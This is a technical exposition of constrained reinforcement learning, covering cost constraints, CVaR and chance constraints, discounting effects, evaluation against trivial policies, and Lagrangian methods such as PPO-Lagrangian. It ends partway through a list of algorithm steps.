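# Constraint-satisfying reinforcement learning policies and how to evaluate them

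## Reward, cost and the constrained decision problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent may control a simulated robot, play a video game or write replies as a language model. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, cost, which records unsafe or forbidden events. The agent must earn as much reward as possible while keeping cost within a limit. In a typical exercise, a wheeled robot moves around a floor with several dangerous areas. The robot earns reward for reaching a series of goals, and every time step it spends inside a dangerous area adds 1 to its cost.

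The second signal is needed because an agent that learns by trial and error will try some harmful actions. In a simulator this does no damage. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) expected simulators to prove inadequate for problems such as interaction with people, and training therefore to move into the real world. A robot training there must not injure anyone, a system that manages a power grid must not damage it, and a question-answering system must not give false answers about medical emergencies. Ray et al. proposed constraints as the standard way to state such requirements.

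### The basic vocabulary

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for the robot, roughly its position, speed and sensor readings) and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent chooses actions using its policy, π, which is usually a neural network that assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in state s. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the process is a Markov decision process.

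The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gains slightly by reaching it sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

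Some methods also learn a model of how the environment behaves and plan with it. Model-free methods instead learn "a controller without learning a model" (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996, *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*) and improve the policy from experience alone. This suits problems where an accurate model is hard to obtain, but it takes a great deal of experience. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015), simulated two-legged robots needed the equivalent of one or two weeks of real time to learn to run and to stand up. This is a serious drawback for safety, because an agent without a model mostly learns that an event is costly by causing it.

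### How a policy improves

A policy gradient method changes all the parameters of the policy network slightly, in the direction that raises expected return. The agent first acts for a while under its current policy. For every step, the method then multiplies ∇log π(a|s), the direction in parameter space that would make the chosen action more likely, by a number for how good the action turned out to be. The average of these products is the direction of the update, which makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. Choosing the number is most of the difficulty. If it is the episode's total return, each action gets credit for rewards that came before it as well as after it, and the gradient estimate becomes noisier as episodes grow longer.

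The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), removes much of this noise, because it measures only whether the action is better or worse than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Nobody knows the true advantage, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict V, and the method works from the critic's errors. The error at one step is eₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). The generalized advantage estimate of Schulman and colleagues adds up the errors from that step onwards with shrinking weights:

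Âₜ = eₜ + (γw)eₜ₊₁ + (γw)²eₜ₊₂ + …

Here w is a number between 0 and 1, originally written λ, which has another meaning in constrained reinforcement learning. At w = 0 the estimate uses a single step, so it is steady but biased wherever the critic is wrong. At w = 1 it uses every reward that followed, which removes the critic's bias but makes the estimate noisier. With cost in place of reward, the same formula estimates how much an action adds to expected cost.

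Even a good gradient doesn't determine how far to move the policy. A step that is too long can ruin the policy, which then collects the data for the next update. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far a single update may move the policy. TRPO takes data from the old policy, multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and maximises the average. This average is a stand-in for the true return, but it ignores that a new policy will visit different states, so it is accurate only close to the old policy. The paper proves that the true return is at least the stand-in minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. At γ = 0.99, the penalty weight the proof requires is nearly 40,000 times the largest advantage,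 which would allow only tiny steps. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the average divergence, 0.01 in the robot experiments, and searches for the best step within it. TRPO learned all four tasks in those experiments, while a method with a fixed penalty weight learned the two easier ones but never learned to hop or walk forward.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, gets a similar effect by simpler means. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) keeps the probability ratio but clips it, typically to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Once the new policy makes a good action 1.2 times as likely as before, making it even more likely no longer raises the objective. Changes that make good actions less likely or bad actions more likely still count in full. The algorithm repeatedly gathers a batch of experience and makes several passes of ordinary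 gradient steps over it. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the objective without clipping averaged −0.39 and the clipped one 0.82. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) takes PPO as its starting point and describes clipping as an approximate trust region without TRPO's heavier computation.

The trust region in TRPO bounds how much the policy changes in one update. It isn't a safety constraint, because an update can stay within that bound and still produce a policy that makes a robot collide with things.

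### The formal problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the formalism of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions added, each with its own limit. Let R(π) be the return that policy π earns on average, and C(π) the total cost it causes on average. With a single cost, the problem is:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A person chooses the cost limit d. When there are several costs, the policy must satisfy Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for each one. A policy that does so is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return.

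C(π) is an average over episodes, so a policy can satisfy the constraint even if some episodes far exceed the limit. For example, under a limit of 25, a policy is feasible if it incurs no cost in 90% of episodes and a cost of 250 in the other 10%. Other kinds of constraint limit the probability of a high-cost episode or the average cost over the worst episodes.

Papers also differ on whether to discount cost. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sums it over a fixed number of steps without a discount, as Ray and colleagues did in their experiments. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts it like reward. The choice changes what the limit d means. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and there is no discount, d is the average number of unsafe steps allowed per episode. With a discount of γ = 0.99, a collision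 at step 100 counts for only 0.37 of a collision at the start, and a robot that stayed in a dangerous area forever would accumulate a total cost of only 100.

The definition specifies which policies are acceptable but does not address the learning process. Ray and colleagues point out that it gives no way to attain or evaluate safe behaviour while the agent is still exploring.

### Why a limit and not a penalty

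A designer could replace the constraint with a fixed penalty, subtracted from the reward for each unsafe event, and train an ordinary algorithm such as PPO on the combined number. Ray and colleagues object mainly that nobody can determine the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may fail to learn anything if it is too severe.

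Suppose, for example, that the robot can take a shortcut through a dangerous area, reaching 20 goals per episode with 10 unsafe steps, or a detour, reaching 15 goals with none. Each goal is worth 1, and the robot may take at most 5 unsafe steps per episode on average. If the penalty per unsafe step is below 0.5, the shortcut scores higher and the robot exceeds the limit in every episode. If the penalty is above 0.5, the detour scores higher. The best policy that meets the limit takes the shortcut in half of the episodes, averaging 17.5 goals and exactly 5 unsafe steps. No penalty makes this policy score higher than all others, because at exactly 0.5 every mixture of the two routes scores the same. The critical penalty also depends on the layout of the floor and the reward per goal, so doubling that reward doubles the critical penalty, while the limit of 5 unsafe steps stays the same.

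The example also illustrates their argument that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, a level at which the requirement is met and further reduction makes the system no safer in any useful sense. The limit d marks that level. A robot with a penalty above 0.5 instead gives up 2.5 goals per episode to go from an acceptable 5 unsafe steps to none, because a penalty doesn't specify an acceptable level. How well this argument fits depends on the harm. A tolerable rate may exist for brushing against a fragile object, but the only plausible saturation point for injuring a person is zero, which makes the constraint much harder to meet.

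Ray and colleagues add that a fixed trade-off between reward and cost does not address safety during training, even if the final policy avoids every hazard. Neither does a limit on the final policy's cost, so a constraint improves on a fixed trade-off in this respect only if the learning method also stays within the limit during training.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, have since made this case for deep learning in general. They show that no penalty weight gives the right answer to a small problem, minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a limit for x between 0 and π/2. Any weight below 1 gives the point that ignores the limit, and any weight above 1 gives the point furthest below the limit, where the objective is worst. They also trained a classifier under the requirement that its average predicted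 probability for one class be at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the 70% target, and the closest one that met the requirement reached 74% accuracy. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit the target for 15 of 20 settings, with 84% accuracy. They concede that a finer search might have found a working penalty, and neither problem involves reinforcement learning. Their remaining argument does not depend on experiments, and it applies to reinforcement learning too. Raising a stated limit visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight relaxes it in a way that can pass for routine tuning.

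Fixed penalties are not always so sensitive to the choice of weight. In the PPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues also tried fixed penalties on policy change, with weights from 0.3 to 10, and the scores stayed between 0.62 and 0.72. Adaptive weights did only slightly better, at 0.68 to 0.74. But a poorly chosen weight in those experiments only reduced performance somewhat, while a safety penalty that misses its target has failed at its purpose. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold, where a hard limit would be stricter than the problem warrants. They also accept that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data.

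### Whether constraints only move the problem

A more basic criticism is that constraints move the specification problem from the reward function to the cost function without solving it. Reward functions that look correct often encourage behaviour nobody intended. A constrained problem also needs a cost function, and if the designer leaves some kind of harm out of it, the agent is free to cause that harm.

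In response to this criticism, Ray and colleagues argued that people need not write cost functions by hand. Techniques that learn reward functions from human data, such as judgements about which of two behaviours is better, can learn cost functions just as well. Ray and colleagues also conjectured that separating what an agent should do from what it should not do makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. For example, a reward function for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost function for striking a human applies whatever the agent is building.

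In 2019 this was an untested conjecture, but it has since gained some experimental support. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that constraints learned with a simulated four-legged robot transferred to a point-shaped robot with a different task and to the four-legged robot with two of its legs disabled. Both reached expert-level performance under the transferred constraints. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) extracts a task-independent constraint from demonstrations and applies it to new objects in simulation. These results make reuse credible for simulated robots, but the original worry remains, because a cost function learned from people can still omit a harm that was absent from the data.

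A learned cost function can also be too restrictive. In the 2020 experiments, two comparison methods produced constraints that forbade too many combinations of state and action. These constraints kept robots from doing their task properly, so they earned less reward than a robot trained without constraints.

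## What it means to satisfy a constraint without giving up the task

Policies that behave very differently can satisfy the same constraint. Suppose three policies each run for ten episodes of one task, with a limit of d = 25 on average cost. Policy A has a return of 20 in every episode, with a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth. Policy B has a return of 20 and a cost of 24 in every episode. Policy C does nothing, so its return and cost are both 0. The average costs are 20, 24 and 0, so all three policies are feasible, and A looks slightly safer than B by average cost.

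A's problem is one very bad episode, which doesn't show in the average. A different kind of constraint would detect it. C causes no harm, so no constraint on cost can rule it out, and a separate standard for reward is needed.

### Six kinds of constraint

Let Z = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … be the total cost of one episode, where cₜ ≥ 0 is the cost of step t. Z varies between episodes because starting positions differ and both the environment and the policy may involve chance. C(π) is the mean of Z.

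The expected cumulative constraint, the one in the standard CMDP, limits this mean:

E[Z] ≤ d

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that constraints on expected cumulative cost are popular because they have the same form as expected return, which makes the two easy to combine in one objective.

A chance constraint limits how often an episode may exceed d:

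P(Z > d) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.05, at most one episode in twenty may exceed the cost limit. A stricter version limits the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must avoid every obstacle for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Neither version limits how badly the remaining episodes can violate the constraint.

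Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, fills that gap. It is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Here q(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. The constraint is CVaR(α) ≤ d. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) estimates CVaR at α = 0.1 by running a policy for 100 episodes and averaging the ten highest costs. Earlier, *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) presented learning algorithms for both chance and CVaR constraints, aimed at rare, high-consequence events.

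The almost-sure cumulative constraint applies the limit to every episode:

P(Z ≤ d) = 1

A per-step constraint drops the sum and limits each step separately:

P(cₜ ≤ ε) = 1 for every t

A per-step limit caps the highest single cost in an episode. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such a limit for systems that must never enter an unsafe region. The limit restricts how high the cost can be at each step, but not how long it can stay high, so a robot arm under a force limit may press just below that limit indefinitely. Some papers use a milder version that limits only the expected cost of each step.

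Finally, the zero-cost constraint forbids every unsafe event:

P(cₜ = 0 for every t) = 1

If the ten episodes represent each policy's behaviour exactly, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps, the three policies fare as follows.

| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative, d = 25 | met (20) | met (24) | met (0) |
| Chance, d = 25, δ = 0.05 | broken (0.1) | met (0) | met (0) |
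| CVaR, d = 25, α = 0.1 | broken (200) | met (24) | met (0) |
| Almost-sure cumulative, d = 25 | broken | met | met |
| Per-step, ε = 0.1 | broken | depends | met |
| Zero-cost | broken | broken | met |

A would pass the chance constraint at δ = 0.1, since exactly one episode in ten exceeds the limit. It breaks the per-step limit on at least one step, because a total of 200 over 1,000 steps averages 0.2 per step. B may or may not break the per-step limit. Its total cost of 24 could come from 24 steps that cost 1 each, which would break the limit, or from 1,000 steps that cost 0.024 each, which would not.

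Ten episodes can show that a policy violates an almost-sure constraint, but cannot show that it satisfies one. A policy with A's true rate of one bad episode in ten would have no bad episodes in 35% of ten-episode evaluations.

### Which constraints imply which

Four of the six constraints form a chain in which each implies the next. A policy that meets the zero-cost constraint meets the almost-sure cumulative constraint for any d. If no episode costs more than d, the average of the worst episodes cannot exceed d, so the CVaR constraint holds. If the worst episodes average at most d, so do all episodes together. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves this last step by splitting the mean into two parts. For α = 0.1, the mean is 0.1 times the average of the worst tenth plus 0.9 times the average of the rest, which cannot exceed the average of the worst tenth. For A, the mean is 0.1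 × 200 + 0.9 × 0 = 20.

The converse of each implication is false. A meets the expected constraint but violates the CVaR constraint. If the worst of a policy's 100 episodes costs 100 and the next nine cost 10 each, its CVaR over those ten is 19. This policy meets the CVaR constraint but violates the almost-sure constraint, because its worst episode costs four times the limit. B meets the almost-sure constraint but violates the zero-cost constraint.

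The CVaR constraint also implies a chance constraint with δ = α. If more than a tenth of episodes had a cost over 25, every episode in the worst tenth would have a cost over 25, and their average would violate the CVaR constraint. Chance and expected constraints do not imply each other. Policy A meets the expected constraint but fails the chance constraint at δ = 0.05. A policy with a cost of 1,000 in 4% of episodes and zero otherwise meets that chance constraint but fails the expected constraint, because its mean cost is 40.

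A designer can still enforce a strict constraint by setting a low enough limit on the mean. The worst tenth of episodes cannot contribute more than the whole mean, so their average cost is at most ten times the mean. A limit of 2.5 on expected cost therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1. Similarly, Wachi and colleagues show in their survey that the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting that expected number to 0.1 ensures that at least 90% of episodes contain no unsafe steps.

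Such conversions are safe but overly conservative. If each unsafe step counts as 1, policy A has an expected total of 20 per episode, 200 times the limit of 0.1, yet 90% of its episodes contain no unsafe steps. The bound is loose whenever unsafe steps come in clusters, as they do when a robot gets stuck against an obstacle.

Two of the relations are exact equivalences. Because costs are never negative, their mean is zero only if every cost is zero. The zero-cost constraint is thus the same as an expected constraint with d = 0, a fact that Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, use to apply standard algorithms to it. The other equivalence turns a limit on a whole episode into a limit on each step. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, keep track of the remaining budget:

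b₀ = d, bₜ₊₁ = (bₜ − cₜ)/γ

Without discounting (γ = 1), each step subtracts its cost from the remaining budget bₜ. The episode stays within d exactly when every step satisfies cₜ ≤ bₜ. A per-step condition is easier to enforce because the agent needs to predict only the cost of its next action, not the cost of the rest of the episode. However, the policy must take the remaining budget as an input along with the state.

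Converting in the other direction, from a per-step constraint to a cumulative one, is simpler. *FISAR* (2020) assigns a cost of 1 to each violating step and adds up the costs without a discount. The two constraints match exactly only if the limit on this sum is zero.

### How often the mean misleads

Policies like A are common in experiments. Tetteh and Fleming tested policies from five standard algorithms on navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used suite of simulated robot tasks developed from Ray and colleagues' suite. In the task PointGoal1, a small robot has to reach goals without entering hazards, and the cost limit is 25. Only constrained policy optimization (CPO) had a mean cost below the limit, at 19, but the mean cost in its worst tenth of episodes was 139. CPO also earned a return of only 2.9, while three algorithms that exceeded the limit earned returns of about 25.

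The costs in PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal, matched A's even more closely. A policy trained with Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm had a mean cost of 20 per episode and a mean of 204 in the worst tenth of episodes. The second figure is about ten times the first, the highest ratio possible, so almost all of the cost fell in that tenth. Like A, the policy rarely failed but incurred very large costs when it did. Its return was only −0.1, so it also achieved little of the task, as C did.

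Good returns can hide the same problem. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated car on a similar task, CarGoal1, with an ordinary limit of 25 on expected cost. The car met this limit, with a return of 36.7 and a mean cost of 19.2, but 29% of episodes cost more than 25, and those episodes cost 48 on average.

### How discounting changes the limit

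Because a discount changes what the limit means, a mismatch between training and testing can cause a tenfold error. Consider a policy that costs 0.025 at every step of a 1,000-step episode. Without a discount, the total is 25, exactly at the limit. With γ = 0.99, it is

0.025 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 2.5

If a training method compares this discounted total with a limit of 25, the policy appears to have used a tenth of its budget. The cost could rise to 0.25 per step, or 250 per episode, before the discounted total reached the limit.

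Lowering the training limit to 2.5 fixes this only if cost accumulates at a steady rate. A run of 25 consecutive unsafe steps, each costing 1, has a discounted cost of about 22 at the start of an episode, well over the lowered limit, but only about 0.001 at the end. The problem disappears only at d = 0, because a discounted sum of costs is zero exactly when the undiscounted sum is.

Tetteh and Fleming note this mismatch in the implementations they tested, which train their value functions on discounted costs but are evaluated on the sum of undiscounted costs. A method can avoid the tenfold error by comparing the limit with the actual costs of recent episodes, but its critic will still give little weight to costs more than a few hundred steps ahead.

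Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave their agents the running total of reward and cost as an input, and found that agents with a discounted running total did much worse than all other variants. One likely reason is that the discounted version divides the total by γ at every step. With γ = 0.99, a cost from the first step would grow about 23,000-fold over 1,000 steps, so the agent would have to handle a very wide range of totals.

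Discounting can also void a guarantee. Mestres and colleagues prove that a suitable cumulative constraint ensures that the probability of an unsafe episode is at most δ, provided there is no discount. With a discount, the bound becomes δ multiplied by

κ = (1 − γᵀ)/(T(1 − γ)γᵀ⁻¹)

where T is the number of steps. For short episodes or γ very close to 1, κ is near 1 and little changes. For T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, it is about 2,300. A target of one unsafe episode in a thousand then yields a bound of 230%, which guarantees nothing. Mestres and colleagues nonetheless use a discount in their experiments, because it worked better in practice.

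For tasks without a natural end, *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) instead uses a limit on the long-run average cost per step. A steady cost of 0.025 per step averages 0.025 however long the task lasts.

### Satisfaction at the end and satisfaction throughout

The constraints so far apply to one policy, but training produces a sequence of policies, π₁ to π_N. Final-policy satisfaction requires only that the last one meet the limit:

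C(π_N) ≤ d

Satisfaction throughout training requires it of every policy the agent uses along the way:

C(πₙ) ≤ d for every n from 1 to N

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) sets this second condition for its learner. The condition still limits only the mean cost of each policy, so a learner could meet it with a long series of policies like policy A. Wachi, Hashimoto and their co-authors set a stricter condition, that no step of any training episode may break its limit.

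Averaging over training hides early harm, just as averaging over episodes hides A's bad episode. Suppose a learner's first ten policies each incur a cost of 200 per episode and the next ninety incur none. If each policy runs for the same number of episodes, the average cost over training is 20 per episode, which is within the limit even though the first ten policies far exceeded it. The cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of environment steps, also hides this harm. Wendl and colleagues instead report the largest cost recorded at any point in training, which would be 200 here.

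Which condition matters depends on where training takes place. Wagner and colleagues judge only the final policy because they assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no damage. That assumption fails for an agent that learns on real hardware or keeps learning after deployment. Wendl and colleagues trained a small remote-controlled race car on a real track with obstacles, where every violation during learning was real. The car stayed within its limit throughout and ended with about twice the reward of its initial policy.

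An agent must know something in advance to avoid violations from the first step. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), an agent that starts with a strictly safe policy and knows its cost can aim for no violation, while an agent that knows only that such a policy exists can aim to keep its total violation bounded. The race car began with a cautious policy from a simulator and returned to it whenever its own plan looked too costly. Other strict methods, which a later section covers, rely on an emergency stop or on assumptions about how costs vary between similar situations.

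In practice, the kind of constraint is linked to when it is satisfied. In the survey's catalogue, only one of the methods that learn by interaction under an expected cumulative constraint guarantees safety during training, while nearly all of the methods for almost-sure per-step constraints do. This is probably because an agent can check a single action before taking it, but can't easily know the expected cost of a whole policy without running it.

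Guarantees for a whole training run also weaken as the run gets longer. Mestres and colleagues prove that cost stays near the limit, with a small chance of failure at each update, and these chances add up. To keep the total chance of failure below 5% over 1,000 updates, the chance at each update must be only 0.005%. They acknowledge that their experiments do not meet some of the proof's conditions, although violation rates stayed low.

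### Non-trivial reward

Policy C passes every test so far, so showing that a policy satisfies its constraint means little without a standard for return. Tetteh and Fleming give the same reason for always measuring cost and return together: a policy can reduce its cost by no longer performing the task. An adequate standard compares the policy's return with the returns of four reference policies.

- The idle policy takes no action, or whichever action comes closest to none.
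- The random policy chooses every action at random.
- The unconstrained policy comes from training on reward alone.
- The best feasible policy has the highest return of all policies that satisfy the constraint.

Let R₀ be the return of the idle or the random policy, whichever is higher. A policy's return is non-trivial if it exceeds R₀ by clearly more than the variation between training runs. How far above R₀ it lies is a separate question, which a ratio can answer:

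(R(π) − R₀)/(R(best feasible) − R₀)

The ratio is 0 for a policy that does no better than avoiding the task, and 1 for one that solves the constrained problem.

The best feasible return is usually unknown. The highest return that any feasible policy has reached is a lower bound on it, and the return of a well-trained unconstrained policy is roughly an upper bound. Together they give a range for the ratio. In the earlier example of the robot with two routes, the idle policy earns 0, the detour 15, and the unconstrained policy 20. The best policy within the limit of 5 unsafe steps earns 17.5. The detour therefore earns 86% of the best feasible return but only 75% of the unconstrained return. The gap between these percentages can be much wider under a very tight limit, so a low share of the unconstrained return does not prove that a policy is bad.

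A simpler and common test is whether the return is positive. Wagner and colleagues mark a method's result as best only if, among other conditions, its reward is positive. This test excludes some real failures. On one of their navigation tasks, where reward comes from moving towards goals, CPO averaged −1.5 and a related method, C-TRPO, averaged −2.5, both below the 0 that a motionless robot would have earned.

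But policies that do almost nothing can also pass the test. On a task in which a one-legged robot hops forward within a speed limit, C-TRPO earned a return of 4.2 with practically no violations, while CPO earned 880, also without violations. Both returns are positive, although C-TRPO's is less than half a percent of CPO's.

The more basic flaw is that the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary. If a designer adds 1 to the reward at every step of a 1,000-step episode, every policy's return rises by 1,000 and the best policy stays the same. C would then have a return of 1,000 for doing nothing. The ratio above doesn't change, because the added 1,000 cancels out.

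Even a non-trivial average return can mislead if a policy earns its reward in some episodes and stays within the cost limit only in others. Suppose a policy does nothing in half of its episodes and returns 40 at a cost of 48 in the other half. Its average return is 20 and its average cost is 24, the same as B's, but it never does the task within the limit. Tetteh and Fleming observed something close to this. On PointButton1, where the robot has to press the right buttons, only 7% of their algorithm's episodes had both a high return and a cost within the limit. On PointGoal2, a harder version of the goal task, the episodes within the limit had returns near zero.

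### The return-cost frontier

The best feasible return depends on the limit. The return-cost frontier is the curve that shows how:

F(d) = the highest R(π) among policies with C(π) ≤ d

F never falls as d rises, because every policy that satisfies a tight limit also satisfies a looser one. It levels off once the limit allows the unconstrained policy. For the robot with two routes, F(d) = 15 + 0.5d up to d = 10, and 20 from there on. The slope of 0.5 means that, below d = 10, the robot gives up half a goal for each additional unsafe step it must avoid. This slope is also the critical penalty from that example, which Lagrangian methods try to learn.

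A single policy is one point on or below this curve. Policies A and B have equal returns, but A has a lower mean cost, so A counts as the better policy on this curve. That ranking holds only for mean cost, and each kind of constraint has its own frontier. With the two routes and a limit of 5 unsafe steps, the best achievable returns are as follows.

| Constraint, with d = 5 | Share of episodes using the shortcut | Best return |
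|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative | 50% | 17.5 |
| Chance, δ = 0.1 | 10% | 15.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 5% | 15.25 |
| Almost-sure cumulative | 0% | 15 |

Each use of the shortcut breaks the limit for that episode, so the almost-sure constraint never permits it. This stricter constraint reduces the number of goals by 2.5 here, but at d = 10 it would not reduce it at all, because the shortcut would always stay within the limit.

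The frontier also shows whether C could have earned a higher return without violating the constraint. It could have if some policy completes the task without any violation, because F(0) is then above C's return. If no policy does, C is as good as any policy can be under a zero-cost constraint, and the problem is the choice of task or limit. When the best feasible return equals R₀, no feasible policy can earn non-trivial reward, so a low score is not evidence about the algorithm.

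Researchers rarely know the true frontier, so they often can't tell which case they face. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints on PointGoal1. None of the resulting policies brought CVaR within the limit, and as the penalties on cost grew, returns approached zero while CVaR stayed above about 130. The task may allow nothing better, although several methods kept CVaR within the limit at high returns on simulated running and hopping tasks.

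Moghimi and Ávila Pires's results on CarGoal1 suggest that better methods could succeed at navigation as well. They replaced the limit on mean cost with a penalty only on cost above 25. One version of their agent earned a return of 30.1, compared with 36.7 under the ordinary constraint, and exceeded the limit in 0.7% of episodes instead of 29%. The episodes over the limit had an average cost of 33, so CVaR over the worst tenth of episodes would have been below 26 even if all the others in that tenth had a cost of exactly 25. CarGoal1 uses a different robot from PointGoal1, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. But return fell by only 18%, which makes weak methods a more plausible explanation than an impossible task for the poor results on PointGoal1.

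### Whether a limit on average cost deserves the name safety

Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses the expected cumulative constraint, but several researchers think "safe" is too strong a word for it. When no rate of harm is tolerable, Wagner and colleagues regard a positive limit as just another setting to tune. They tested existing methods with limits of 0 and 15. On the easier tasks, the looser limit made policies much less safe and increased reward little. On the harder tasks, it raised reward modestly but made policies clearly less safe.

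Wachi, Hashimoto and their co-authors give the example of Mars rovers, which a single violation could destroy. NASA's engineers want safety with high probability, and a good average over many episodes gives little assurance for a vehicle that has only one. Moghimi and Ávila Pires add that the best policy under a constraint that only has to hold in expectation may combine rare catastrophes with frequent excessive caution. The robot that alternates between shortcut and detour is a mild example.

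However, safety in ordinary usage rarely means the absence of all risk. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, quote a general definition that includes keeping known hazards to "an acceptable level of risk". When harms add up over many episodes, the mean cost per episode is the right quantity to limit. If each unit of cost is a scratched parcel, a warehouse that runs 1,000 episodes will have about 20,000 scratches with policy A and 24,000 with policy B, so A is better. Wagner and colleagues accept limits on expected cost for wear and resource use. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) makes nearly the same distinction, with limits on episode totals for energy consumption and per-step limits for accidents.

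Much of this dispute is about what the cost measures. If an episode costs 1 when it contains any accident and 0 otherwise, its mean cost is the probability of an accident, and a constraint on expected cost becomes a chance constraint. A then scores 0.1 and B scores 1, so A is much safer. If an episode instead costs 1 when its original total exceeds 25, A still scores 0.1 but B scores 0. The mean is appropriate in both cases, and the ranking depends entirely on which event causes the harm. The criticism therefore applies to the mean of a count of unsafe steps when harm is not proportional to that count.

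Choosing a better cost is harder in practice than in theory. Mestres and colleagues found that learning tended to stall when they used the all-or-nothing version directly, possibly because the signal was too sparse, so they trained on a smoother per-step cost instead. Current methods also often fail to meet stricter constraints. On the four hardest tasks that Wagner and colleagues tested, their method completed 66% to 79% of episodes without a violation, and they recommend additional safeguards at deployment.

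An expected-cost limit can thus be a genuine safety requirement only if harm grows in proportion to cost and there are enough episodes for the average to matter to the people affected. Damage to parcels in a warehouse meets both conditions, but collisions with people do not. If the cost measures such collisions, a policy with a mean cost of 19 satisfies a limit of 25 but still injures people.

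## Penalties whose weight is learned: Lagrangian methods

A fixed penalty on cost often misses the intended cost level because nobody knows the right weight before training. Lagrangian methods learn the penalty's weight, λ, along with the policy. They raise λ while average cost is above the limit and lower it while average cost is below. They work with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm and have become a standard baseline for constrained problems.

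### From the constraint to a penalty

The Lagrangian of a CMDP combines return, cost and limit in one number:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The constrained problem is equivalent to a game in which an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to minimize L. If C(π) is above d, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. Otherwise, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return.

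Lagrangian methods reverse the order and fix λ first. The term λd is then a constant, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches for a given λ. D(λ) is never below the best feasible return, because the best feasible policy has C(π) ≤ d and so loses nothing to the penalty term. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. The slope of D at λ is d − C(π), where π is the best policy for that λ, so a step downhill is

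λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

Here η is the learning rate of λ. The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, which would pay the agent for causing harm.

### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian alternates between this update and ordinary PPO. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the open-source library OmniSafe, describes code that runs one round as follows.

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of steps and records the reward and cost of each. The average total cost per episode estimates C(π).
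2. The algorithm updates λ. With an average cost of 35, a limit of 25 and η = 0.01, λ rises from 0.2 to 0.3.
3. One critic predicts future reward and a second predicts future cost. Together with the recorded data, they give every action a reward advantage and a cost advantage.
4. The algorithm combines the two into one number, (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
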